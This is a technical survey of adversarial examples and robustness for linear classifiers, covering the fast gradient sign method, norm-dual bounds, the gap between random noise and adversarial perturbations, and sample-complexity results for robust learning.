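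They also attacked three linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so d = 784. Each classifier computed ten weighted sums, one per digit, and chose the digit with the largest sum. The most accurate got 7.4% of test digits wrong. An average change of 0.062 per pixel (root mean square, an ℓ2 length of about 1.7) was enough to make it misclassify every training digit. Two neural networks with test errors near 1.6% required similar changes, 0.058 and 0.065. A heavy penalty on the weights raised the required change to 0.14 for a linear classifier, but also raised its test error to 20%.

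Random noise did far less damage. The most accurate linear classifier misclassified 5% of digits with Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, no more than its error on clean training digits, and 15.6% with noise of 0.3.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, and other early researchers attributed them to extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. None of these explanations fits the linear classifiers in Szegedy and colleagues' own tables. A two-class linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it has no pockets.

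### Many small pushes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small changes in high-dimensional inputs. A digital image usually stores each pixel to a precision of 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. But a linear classifier adds up the effects of small changes across all the pixels. An ℓ∞ attack that changes each of d coordinates by at most r can change the score by up to r‖w‖₁, which is rd times the average absolute weight. If r and that average stay fixed, the maximum effect grows in proportion to d.

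Suppose every weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and r = 0.01. The table compares the change in score caused by the attack with the change caused by noise that adds +0.01 or −0.01 to each coordinate at random. It also shows the score of an input whose coordinates are +1 or −1 at random. The last two columns give standard deviations.

| Coordinates d | ‖w‖₁ | Change from the attack | Change from random noise | Score of a random input |
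|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

When no coordinate moves by more than 1% of its size, the attack has little effect on the score with a hundred coordinates, but with a million it shifts the score by ten times its typical size.

The attack's effect must be compared with the score, which can also grow with dimension. If each coordinate of a typical input contributed 0.002 to the correct answer, the score would be 0.002d, and the attack, worth 0.001d, would remove half of it in any dimension. Doubling a picture's resolution by replacing each pixel with four copies also leaves the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary unchanged, if the classifier's weights are copied too. High dimension is therefore dangerous when the evidence in individual coordinates is weak or largely cancels. The textbook *Mathematical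 theory of deep learning* (2024) states this condition as |w·x| being much smaller than the norm of w. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which is correct. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described their account as "currently generally accepted".

Linearity also helps explain why an adversarial example built against one classifier often fools another. The harmful direction depends on the weights, and classifiers trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests, 87% of the examples built against a linear classifier with a moderate weight penalty also fooled the one with the lightest penalty. Only 12% of the examples built against the lightest-penalty classifier fooled the moderate-penalty one, probably because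 their changes were smaller (0.062 per pixel, compared with the 0.1 needed against the moderate-penalty classifier).

### Threes and sevens

The linear account led Goodfellow and colleagues to a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies by r:

δ = r sign(∇ₓ loss).

The perturbation δ = r sign(∇ₓL) maximizes only a linear approximation to the loss L of a neural network over ℓ∞ perturbations of size at most r, but it maximizes the exact loss for logistic regression. The gradient for logistic regression is −y w times a positive number, so δ = −y r sign(w), which is the ℓ∞ attack derived from the dual norm.

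"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of this attack on logistic regression trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of clean digits wrong, and 99% wrong when the attack could change each pixel by up to r = 0.25. Since the attack is exact, the classifier's robust error equals its margin error, so 99% of the digits were either on the wrong side of the boundary or within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 from it. The attack adds a grid of light and dark pixels that has no visible connection with 3s or 7s.

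A quarter of the brightness range is far larger than the precision of a pixel, so the experiment doesn't test the argument in its original form. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the size on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. But the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √784 = 7, and Goodfellow pointed out in a 2015 lecture that an ℓ2 ball of radius 3.96 can contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. An adversary with an ℓ2 limit of 7 could therefore turn one digit into the other, and an error on the result wouldn't show a flaw in the classifier. The 99% error rate is meaningful because the ℓ∞ limit forces the adversary to spread the change evenly across the pixels.

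Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. Adversarial training perturbs each example within its own ball, and its effect fades on examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, while a single penalty added to the total loss never fades. On a maxout neural network, adversarial training worked well at r = 0.25, but even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong for an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, and left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

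### A ceiling set by the class means

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a limit on the robustness of every linear classifier, however it was trained, so better training can't always help. They measure robustness by ρ, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. The margin γ is the smallest such distance, so ρ is at least as large as γ.

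Suppose the two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. The distance of each input from the boundary is then y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. In the average over both classes the offset cancels, which leaves

ρ = w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/(2‖w‖₂),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. By Hölder's inequality this is at most half the distance between the means. Errors loosen the limit. If b = 0 and no input is longer than M, a misclassified input can add at most 2M, so

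ρ ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 2M × (error rate).

We already knew from the convex hulls that γ is at most half the distance between the means, because each mean lies in its class's hull. The new result is that the average input's margin has the same upper bound.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small amount a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A person would sort the images by the line's direction, but a linear classifier can't, because the vertical and horizontal lines give the same image when averaged over all positions. It can still classify perfectly by adding up the pixel values. The class means are 2a√d apart, so no error-free linear classifier has ρ above a√d. With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, this bound is 0.1. For four-pixel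 images, they give a quadratic classifier that detects direction, and its ρ is about 0.71 however small a is.

A linear SVM trained to tell real images of 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1, got 7% of test digits wrong. The average distance from a digit to the SVM's boundary was 0.08, while the average distance to the nearest digit of the other class was 0.72, nine times as much. Even an error-free linear classifier would have been fragile, because its average distance to the boundary could be at most half the distance between the class means, which was 0.14. The bound is loose for this SVM, since its 4.8% training error raises the bound by as much as 0.19.

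A more flexible kernel SVM reached 0.32 on the digits with only 0.5% test error, which supports their view that the problem comes from classifiers being too inflexible for the task. The support is weaker on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, where the linear SVM scored 0.04 and the best kernel SVM only 0.06.

### Why random noise must be √d times larger

An adversarial change of length 0.08 could fool the linear SVM, but the SVM tolerated random noise of length 0.97. The gap arises because a random vector in high dimension has only a small component in any one direction.

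Let x lie at ℓ2 distance D from the boundary, and let u = w/‖w‖₂ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. An adversary who moves x straight along u needs a perturbation of length D to reach the boundary. Random noise has the form ηv, where η is its length and v is a direction drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Only its component along u, η(u·v), can bring the point closer to the boundary.

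Take u as the first coordinate axis, which changes nothing because the sphere looks the same from every side. The squares of the d coordinates of v sum to 1, and by symmetry all have the same average, so the average of (u·v)² is 1/d. The typical size of u·v is therefore 1/√d. Noise of length η moves the point about η/√d towards or away from the boundary, and to cover the distance D it needs

η ≈ √d × D.

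The exact factor depends on how often the noise must succeed. In high dimension, √d (u·v) is close to a standard normal variable, which exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%, so noise that flips the answer 1% of the time has a length of about √d D/2.33. Fawzi and colleagues prove bounds for any dimension, using the fact that u·v exceeds t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²d/2). If we set t = D/η, where η is the length of the noise, and set this bound to 1%, we find that η must be at least 0.31√d D. A matching argument shows that 1.07√d D is enough.

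Their measurements used the same 1% threshold and agree closely with the normal approximation. For the digits, the approximation predicts a ratio of 28/2.33 ≈ 12, and they measured 0.97/0.08 ≈ 12. For the colour photographs, which have 3,072 coordinates, it predicts about 24, and they measured 0.94/0.04, which is between 23 and 24.

This is why a classifier can pass tests with random noise and still be easy to attack, and why training on noise is a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network misclassified 89.4% of fast gradient sign examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size per pixel left the error at 86% to 90%.

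An adversary can benefit without controlling the whole direction of the perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an adversary who chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. About √(m/d) of the length of u lies in such a subspace, so the perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as D. If m is 1% of d, this factor is only 10, whatever the value of d. The paper extends the result to curved boundaries with small curvature.

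Exchanging the roles of weights and noise in the same calculation shows how close a typical input lies to a random boundary through the origin. If w points in a random direction, the distance |w·x|/‖w‖₂ is about ‖x‖₂/√d. For unit-length digits that is about 0.04, so the trained SVM's 0.08 was only a modest improvement. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that convolutional networks with random weights are about equally fragile. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the network's answer, and if most input values are well away from zero, the step's length is of order ‖x‖₂/√d. The proof applies to untrained networks with smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and limited widths.

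### What each norm allows, and which weights resist it

An adversary with an ℓ1 limit does best by changing a few coordinates a lot, and one with an ℓ∞ limit does best by changing all of them a little. An ℓ2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compares the effects on images, where ℓ1 attacks look like salt-and-pepper noise and ℓ2 attacks look like a slight blur.

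The dual norm determines which weight vectors are most vulnerable to an attack. The table compares two weight vectors over 100 features, both with ℓ2 norm 1. One has all weights equal to 0.1, and the other has a single weight of 1 and the rest zero.

| Attack norm | Score lost per unit of r, even weights | Score lost per unit of r, single weight | Penalty that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 1 | ℓ∞ norm of w, which evens out the weights |
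| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | ℓ2 norm of w, as in the usual SVM |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 1 | ℓ1 norm of w, which sets many weights to zero |

Spreading the weights across many features therefore works as a defence against a spammer who can change a few words, but not against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. The score on unaltered inputs also matters, because a classifier that uses only one feature may have little information for telling the classes apart.

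Demontis and colleagues tested the ℓ1 case on a spam filter that recorded the presence or absence of 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files that counted 114 keywords. As the adversary changed more words or keywords, the SVM with an ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly. Its weights are rarely zero, which makes it demanding to run on small devices, so the researchers also tried a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties. This gave reasonable security with far fewer nonzero weights.

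Evenness was measured by ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), which is 1 for equal weights and 1/d for a single nonzero weight. This measure predicted security poorly on the PDF files, where the mixed penalty gave less even weights than the usual SVM but better security. The adversary could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Such an adversary can exploit only the weights that count towards "harmless", whereas the measure includes all of them.

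Sparsity can help against ℓ∞ attacks, as the table would suggest. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows that the linear classifier most robust to ℓ∞ attacks tends to have sparse weights, while dense weights can be nearly optimal against ℓ2 attacks. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) instead makes the input sparse before it reaches the classifier, and reports that this reduces the damage from ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST digits.

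### Norm balls and real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) objected that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They give the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match, who must get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers won't mind, though these changes are very large in every norm. Other attackers have no original to stay close to, and need only an input that doesn't look suspicious or a piece of malware that still works.

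A small norm also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation preserves meaning. Fawzi and colleagues constructed faint pictures of a basketball and a football that differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so an ℓ∞ ball of that radius around one contains the other, while an ℓ2 ball of equal volume does not. They think ℓ∞ is probably the better choice for nearly black-and-white digits, and they conclude that no norm is right for every task. Norms can be even less suitable for data other than images. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) points out that an altered feature list may not correspond to any network traffic or program that could exist.

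The best reply to this criticism accepts most of it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) also calls norm balls a toy game and says explicitly that they do not model real security. Norm balls are useful because they make claims about a defence checkable. An altered image normally comes without a label, so someone would have to decide the right answer. If r is small enough that no allowed change alters the true class, the original label still applies, and the defence succeeds only if it classifies every perturbed image in the ball correctly. This reply is convincing for research on why classifiers fail, but it gives no reason to think that a classifier robust in a norm ball would stop the boxing pirate. Failure in the ball is more informative than robustness there, at least where real attackers can make such small changes.

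### Certificates for linear heads

For a linear classifier the check is a single division: the score over the dual norm of the weights. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, apply it to a linear head, which is a linear classifier that works on learned features instead of raw pixels. Their features are themselves weighted sums of pixels, z = Px, where the matrix P comes from the data. A head with weights u computes

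u·(Px) + b = (Pᵀu)·x + b,

so the whole system is a linear classifier on pixels with weights Pᵀu. Its answer on x is safe from every ℓ∞ attack of radius below y(u·Px + b)/‖Pᵀu‖₁, and the ℓ2 version divides by ‖Pᵀu‖₂. Such a guarantee is called a certificate. This one is exact, in that some perturbation just beyond the radius succeeds, unless it would push a pixel outside its permitted range.

With several classes, the radius is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the gap in scores divided by the dual norm of the difference in weights. The rival with the closest score may not give the smallest value. For example, a gap of 3 and a dual norm of 10 give 0.3, while a gap of 5 and a dual norm of 25 give 0.2.

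Steunou and colleagues compare two ways to choose P. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums that vary most across the data and generally uses every pixel. Sparse PCA keeps only some of the weights, about 5% in their MNIST experiments. They argue that sparsity shrinks both dual norms and so enlarges both radii. For ℓ∞ the effect can be large. A feature with ℓ2 norm 1 has ℓ1 norm 28 if its weights are spread evenly over 784 pixels, but about 6.2 if they are spread evenly over 39, so the same score certifies a radius 4.5 times as large. For ℓ2 the argument fails in their setup because they fix the ℓ2 norm of each feature's weights at 1 under both methods, so zeros alone don't enlarge the radius. They also acknowledge that a sparser P guarantees nothing about the score in the numerator.

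In experiments, sparse PCA had its clearest advantage against ℓ∞ attacks. Under the fast gradient sign attack on MNIST with r = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. But the classifier on top of the features was a small neural network, which the exact certificates do not cover. The accuracies were measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them.

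## From 2018: how many examples robustness requires

The dual norm gives the robust error of a linear classifier whose weights are known, but a learner has to estimate the weights from examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave reasons to doubt that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for robustness, as work on defences had usually assumed. They used adversarial training to fit a neural network to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Under ℓ∞ attack, the network classified nearly every training image correctly but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy carried over to new images much better than its robustness did.

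### A model in which one example can be enough

Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple source of examples, the Gaussian model, to separate the role of data from the quirks of neural networks. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The vector θ has ℓ2 length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), which in 10,000 dimensions allows noise about five times as large as the signal in each coordinate.

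A learner with a single example (x, y) can use the weights w = yx, which equal θ plus noise. The average score on new examples is w·θ, which is about d because the noise in w mostly cancels in the sum. The standard deviation of the score is σ‖w‖₂, or about σ²√d when σ is large, so the average is about √d/σ² standard deviations above zero. If σ = ½d^(1/4), this ratio is about 4 in any high dimension, and the classifier gets roughly one new example in 30,000 wrong.

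An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by r‖w‖₁. The ℓ1 norm adds absolute values, so the noise in the weights does not cancel. When σ is large, each coordinate contributes about 0.8σ, so the attack removes about 0.8rσd from an average score of d. For any fixed r, the attack succeeds once d is large enough, because σ grows with d. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To keep the reduction in score below d, n must grow in proportion to r²σ², which here means r²√d.

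The table works this out for r = 0.25 and σ = ½d^(1/4), with every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1.

| Coordinates d | Noise σ | Ordinary error after one example | Robust error after one example | Examples needed for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.004% | about 50% | about 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.8 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | about 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 50 | 0.003% | nearly 100% | about 120 |

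Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for r up to 1/4, a constant times r²√d examples are enough for the averaged classifier to have robust error of at most 1% with high probability. If r is at most ¼d^(−1/4), one example is enough.

They also prove that no learning method, linear or otherwise, can do much better. Suppose the coordinates of θ are independent standard normals. After n examples, the learner's best guess at θ is the average of yx, shrunk towards zero. An adversary can subtract this guess from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only the training examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can beat chance.

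The norm limit permits this attack as long as no coordinate of the guess exceeds r. A typical coordinate has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. When σ² is of order √d, the attack is therefore permitted until n is of order r²√d/log d, which matches the sufficient number of examples up to a factor of log d. The adversary needs only one vector per class, and the same two vectors work against every classifier trained on those examples.

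If the learner knew θ, the attack could remove at most rd from the average score, which is a quarter of it at r = 0.25. A robust linear classifier therefore exists, but a small sample does not contain enough information to find it.

### Binary inputs and a threshold

The number of examples robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1, similar to MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns, and each coordinate of an input matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. One example is again enough for 1% ordinary error, provided τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4).

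With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, two examples of the same class agree on 52% of coordinates on average. The classifier w = yx therefore has an average score of 400 on new examples, with a standard deviation of about 100. Its weights are all +1 or −1, so ‖w‖₁ is 10,000, and an ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.04 reduces the average score to zero. A learner who knew the pattern exactly could raise the average score to 2,000, which an attack with r = 0.2 would reduce to zero. For linear classifiers, Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound of order r²d/log d on the number of examples needed. The bound applies to r below 3τ, since no linear classifier has small robust error for larger r. When r and τ are both of order d^(−1/4), the bound is of order √d/log d, as in the Gaussian model.

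A slightly nonlinear classifier avoids the difficulty entirely. If the learner first replaces each coordinate by its sign, this removes every perturbation with r below 1, and one example is enough to reach 1% robust error. Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on real images by adding a fixed thresholding layer to a neural network. With this layer, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust on MNIST, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on other images.

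### Which weight limits keep dimension out

Both models describe particular distributions. A more general approach uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels, to estimate how far training loss can differ from loss on new data. Each of the n training inputs xᵢ gets a label sᵢ, +1 or −1, from a fair coin flip. The Rademacher complexity is the largest value of (1/n)Σsᵢ(w·xᵢ) that any classifier w in the class achieves, averaged over all possible flips. This value is large when the classifier's scores agree closely with the flips. A class that can fit random labels well can also fit real training labels by luck.

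*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) starts from a standard theorem about losses between 0 and 1. With 95% probability, the average loss on new examples exceeds the training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus about 4/√n, for every classifier in the class at once. The theorem also covers worst-case losses under attack, so the remaining question is how much an attack raises the complexity.

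For linear classifiers, the attack subtracts r‖w‖∗ from every score, which adds −r‖w‖∗Σsᵢ/n to the coin-flip sum. The flips sᵢ nearly balance, so Σsᵢ is typically about √n in size, and the complexity rises by at most r/(2√n) times the largest dual norm among the permitted weight vectors.

Suppose the learner may use any w whose ℓp norm is at most W. For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ℓ1, and the largest ℓ1 norm of such a w is W d^(1−1/p). Yin and colleagues prove that the factor d^(1−1/p) is unavoidable, up to a constant. The dependence on dimension disappears only when p = 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the result to attacks in any ℓs norm. The factor in front of rW/(2√n) becomes the larger of 1 and d^(1−1/s−1/p), so it does not depend on dimension exactly when 1/s + 1/p is at least 1.

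| Limit on the weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm at most W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm at most W | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ norm at most W | 1 | √d | d |

For MNIST's 784 pixels, √d is 28. The usual SVM limits the ℓ2 norm of its weights, so this factor applies under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks. In experiments on 1,000 MNIST digits, Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap between robust training error and robust test error, and that the gap widened as the number of input features grew.

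The table compares limits with the same W, which makes the ℓ1 limit look better than it is. If the evidence is spread thinly over all coordinates, cutting the ℓ1 norm of evenly spread weights from √d to 1 divides every score by √d. The ℓ1 limit removes the dimension from the complexity term, but these smaller scores raise the training loss. An ℓ1 limit helps when a few features carry most of the evidence.

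Rademacher bounds also hold for every classifier in the class at once, including ones that no sensible learner would choose. A large Rademacher complexity therefore weakens the guarantee but does not prove that a good learner needs more examples.

### Separated classes and the ratio of r to γ

In both of Schmidt and colleagues' models the classes overlap, so the distribution has no margin. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, consider data for which some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius r. This condition allows r to equal γ. At that radius, a perfect defence is impossible on a finite data set but possible on some continuous distributions, because inputs at exactly distance γ from the boundary can have probability zero.

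A classical result for ordinary accuracy is that the maximum-margin classifier has an expected error of order (L/γ)²/n after n examples, with no explicit dependence on dimension. Here L is the largest Euclidean distance between any two inputs and γ is the ℓ2 margin.

Robust error behaves differently when r equals γ, because only one boundary is then perfectly robust. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every learning method and every n, some distribution separable at radius r forces an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n. The result holds for attacks in every ℓp norm with p greater than 1, and for distributions where L/γ stays below a fixed number above 20, so ordinary error still falls like 1/n. To find the robust boundary, the learner must see examples near the edges of the classes, and the number of such examples it needs grows with d. Many other boundaries have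 no ordinary error, and finding one of those is much easier.

The gap shrinks when r is well below γ. For boundaries through the origin, Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron. The learner starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time, replacing each input with z, its worst perturbation against the current weights. If the classifier gets z wrong, the learner adds yz to w.

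The usual perceptron argument limits the number of mistakes. Suppose some boundary is at Euclidean distance at least g from every perturbed input, and let u be the unit vector perpendicular to it. Suppose also that no perturbed input is longer than M. Each mistake raises w·u by at least g and raises ‖w‖₂² by at most M². After k mistakes, ‖w‖₂ is at least kg and at most M√k, so k is at most (M/g)². The average error rate over n examples is therefore at most (M/g)²/n, which again does not contain d.

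For ℓ2 attacks the remaining margin g is γ − r, and the perturbed inputs are at most L + 2r apart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' bound on robust error is then of order ((L + 2r)/(γ − r))²/n. The table shows how this bound grows with r when L = 25γ.

| r/γ | (L + 2r)/(γ − r) | Bound relative to r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 268 | 115 |
| 0.99 | 2,698 | about 11,600 |

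By this measure, the learner needs about a quarter more examples when the attack radius is a tenth of the margin, and over a hundred times as many when it is nine tenths. These are upper bounds, and for r close to γ a bound of order d/n is better.

For ℓ∞ attacks, dimension can still matter even though d does not appear explicitly, because it affects the distance between perturbed inputs. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r has a Euclidean diameter of 2r√d, which is 5.6 for 784 pixels and r = 0.1, so perturbed inputs can be at least that far apart.

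### What the best robust classifier gives up

When classes overlap, even a learner with unlimited data may have to choose between accuracy and robustness. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the best robust classifier for two normal classes with means μ and −μ, the same noise in every direction, and attacks of ℓ2 norm at most r. This classifier would be the most accurate if both means were closer to zero by r. No nonlinear classifier does better, because among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a halfspace gains the least probability when its boundary moves outwards by r.

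If the classes are equally common, shifting the means toward each other doesn't move the boundary, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. The two classifiers differ when one class is rarer. Suppose the means are at +1 and −1 on a line, the noise has standard deviation 1, and 20% of examples are positive. The most accurate boundary is at ln(0.8/0.2)/2 ≈ 0.69. For r = 0.5, the shifted means are at ±0.5, and the most robust boundary is at ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

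| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at r = 0.5 | Positives missed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Most robust | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |
| Always answers −1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The robust classifier is 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate classifier, but its robust error is 2.2 points lower. Under attack, the most accurate classifier does slightly worse than one that ignores its input. The lost accuracy falls on the rarer class, since the robust classifier misses nearly two thirds of positives even without an attack. If the positives are tumours or fraudulent payments, this may be a bad trade-off.

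Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally common. The best robust linear classifier moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by r, stopping at zero, so it ignores features whose means are within r of zero. With means ±(2, 0.3), noise of standard deviation 1 and r = 0.5, it uses only the first feature. Its ordinary error is 2.28% and its robust error is 6.7%, compared with 2.16% and 7.3% for the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

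*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a starker example of how the norm matters. Suppose the noise in every coordinate has standard deviation 1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by at most r = 6/√d (an ℓ∞ bound). If the mean is (6, 0, …, 0), the best robust error in high dimension is close to the best ordinary error, about one in a billion. If every coordinate of the mean is 6/√d, the best ordinary error is the same, but the adversary can move both class means to zero, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%.

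Dan and colleagues also show how quickly a learner can approach the best robust classifier. Averaging yx, as Schmidt and colleagues did, converges to the most accurate classifier, which is generally not the most robust one, so its robust error generally stays above the minimum. Dan and colleagues instead estimate the mean and covariance of the data, then shift the estimated mean before computing the weights. The excess robust error then falls in proportion to d/n, as excess ordinary error does, and no method can do better apart from lower-order factors. For ℓ2 attacks with r below ‖μ‖₂ and noise of standard deviation 1, the excess robust error is larger than the excess ordinary error by a factor of roughly exp(r‖μ‖₂ − r²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, that factor is about 1.3 for r = 0.1 and 12 for r = 1. The formula applies to large samples, so it doesn't cover the first few examples in the Gaussian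 model, where Schmidt and colleagues found their gap.

### Why the worst case does not get worse

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) seems to contradict Schmidt and colleagues' paper from the same year. It proves that norm-bounded attacks do not raise the standard bound on the number of examples that guarantees a nearly optimal halfspace for any distribution.

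That bound depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For halfspaces, it is d + 1. The corresponding quantity under attack is the largest number of labelled examples on which halfspaces can produce every pattern of robustly right and robustly wrong answers. Cullina and colleagues show that this is also d + 1.

The following argument shows why d + 2 examples are too many. Let tᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖∗ be the signed distance of example i from the boundary. The vectors yᵢ(xᵢ, 1) have d + 1 coordinates, so any d + 2 of them are linearly dependent. So there are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, such that Σaᵢtᵢ = 0 for every w and b. We can flip all their signs if necessary, so that the positive aᵢ sum to at least as much as the negative ones in absolute value.

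Suppose a halfspace is robustly right on the examples with positive aᵢ and robustly wrong on those with negative aᵢ. Then tᵢ is above r for the first group and at most r for the second. The positive terms outweigh the negative ones, so the sum can't be zero, and no halfspace produces this pattern. When r = 0, the same argument proves the ordinary result.

The two papers are consistent because they make different comparisons. A guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one, and some distributions already require a number of examples proportional to d for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. An attack raises the requirement there from one example to about √d, which is still far below the worst-case number. The attack makes easy problems harder but doesn't increase the number of examples needed for the hardest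 ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' separated data show the same pattern, with an ordinary error of order 1/n and a robust error that can be as high as order d/n.

### The 2026 bounds for general classes

Halfspaces are easier to learn robustly than some other classes. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro described a class with VC dimension 1 and a choice of perturbation sets for which any method that returns a member of the class, including minimising robust error on the training set, can fail however many examples the learner has. They also found a method that works for every class of finite VC dimension by combining several members, but their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in that dimension.

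*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced the bound to one linear in the VC dimension D. It used bagging, a classic technique that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the training data and takes a majority vote. Here each classifier minimises robust error on its own resample. If some member of the class has zero robust error, the vote's robust error after n examples is of order D/n.

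A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) published the same rate, derived independently, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They also show that when no member of the class is perfect, the excess robust error is at most of order √(D/n), whereas Montasser's bound has an additional factor of log n. Both of Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates match the best possible rates for ordinary learning, up to constants.

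The proof for the perfect case builds each resample by keeping every training example with probability ½. If a classifier makes a robust mistake on a training example, its resample must have omitted that example, because training would otherwise have prevented the mistake. Suppose we leave out each example in turn, and the vote of classifiers trained on the remaining data fails on q of the omitted examples. Then, for each of these q examples, at least a quarter of all resamples produce a classifier that errs on the same perturbed input.

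At least one resample in 16 must then yield a classifier with q/5 or more of these mistakes. Any given pattern of q/5 mistakes requires the resample to omit q/5 particular examples, which has probability 2^(−q/5). The VC dimension limits the number of possible patterns to polynomial growth in q. Their combined probability can therefore reach 1/16 only if q is at most 60D, so the vote fails on at most 60D of the n left-out examples.

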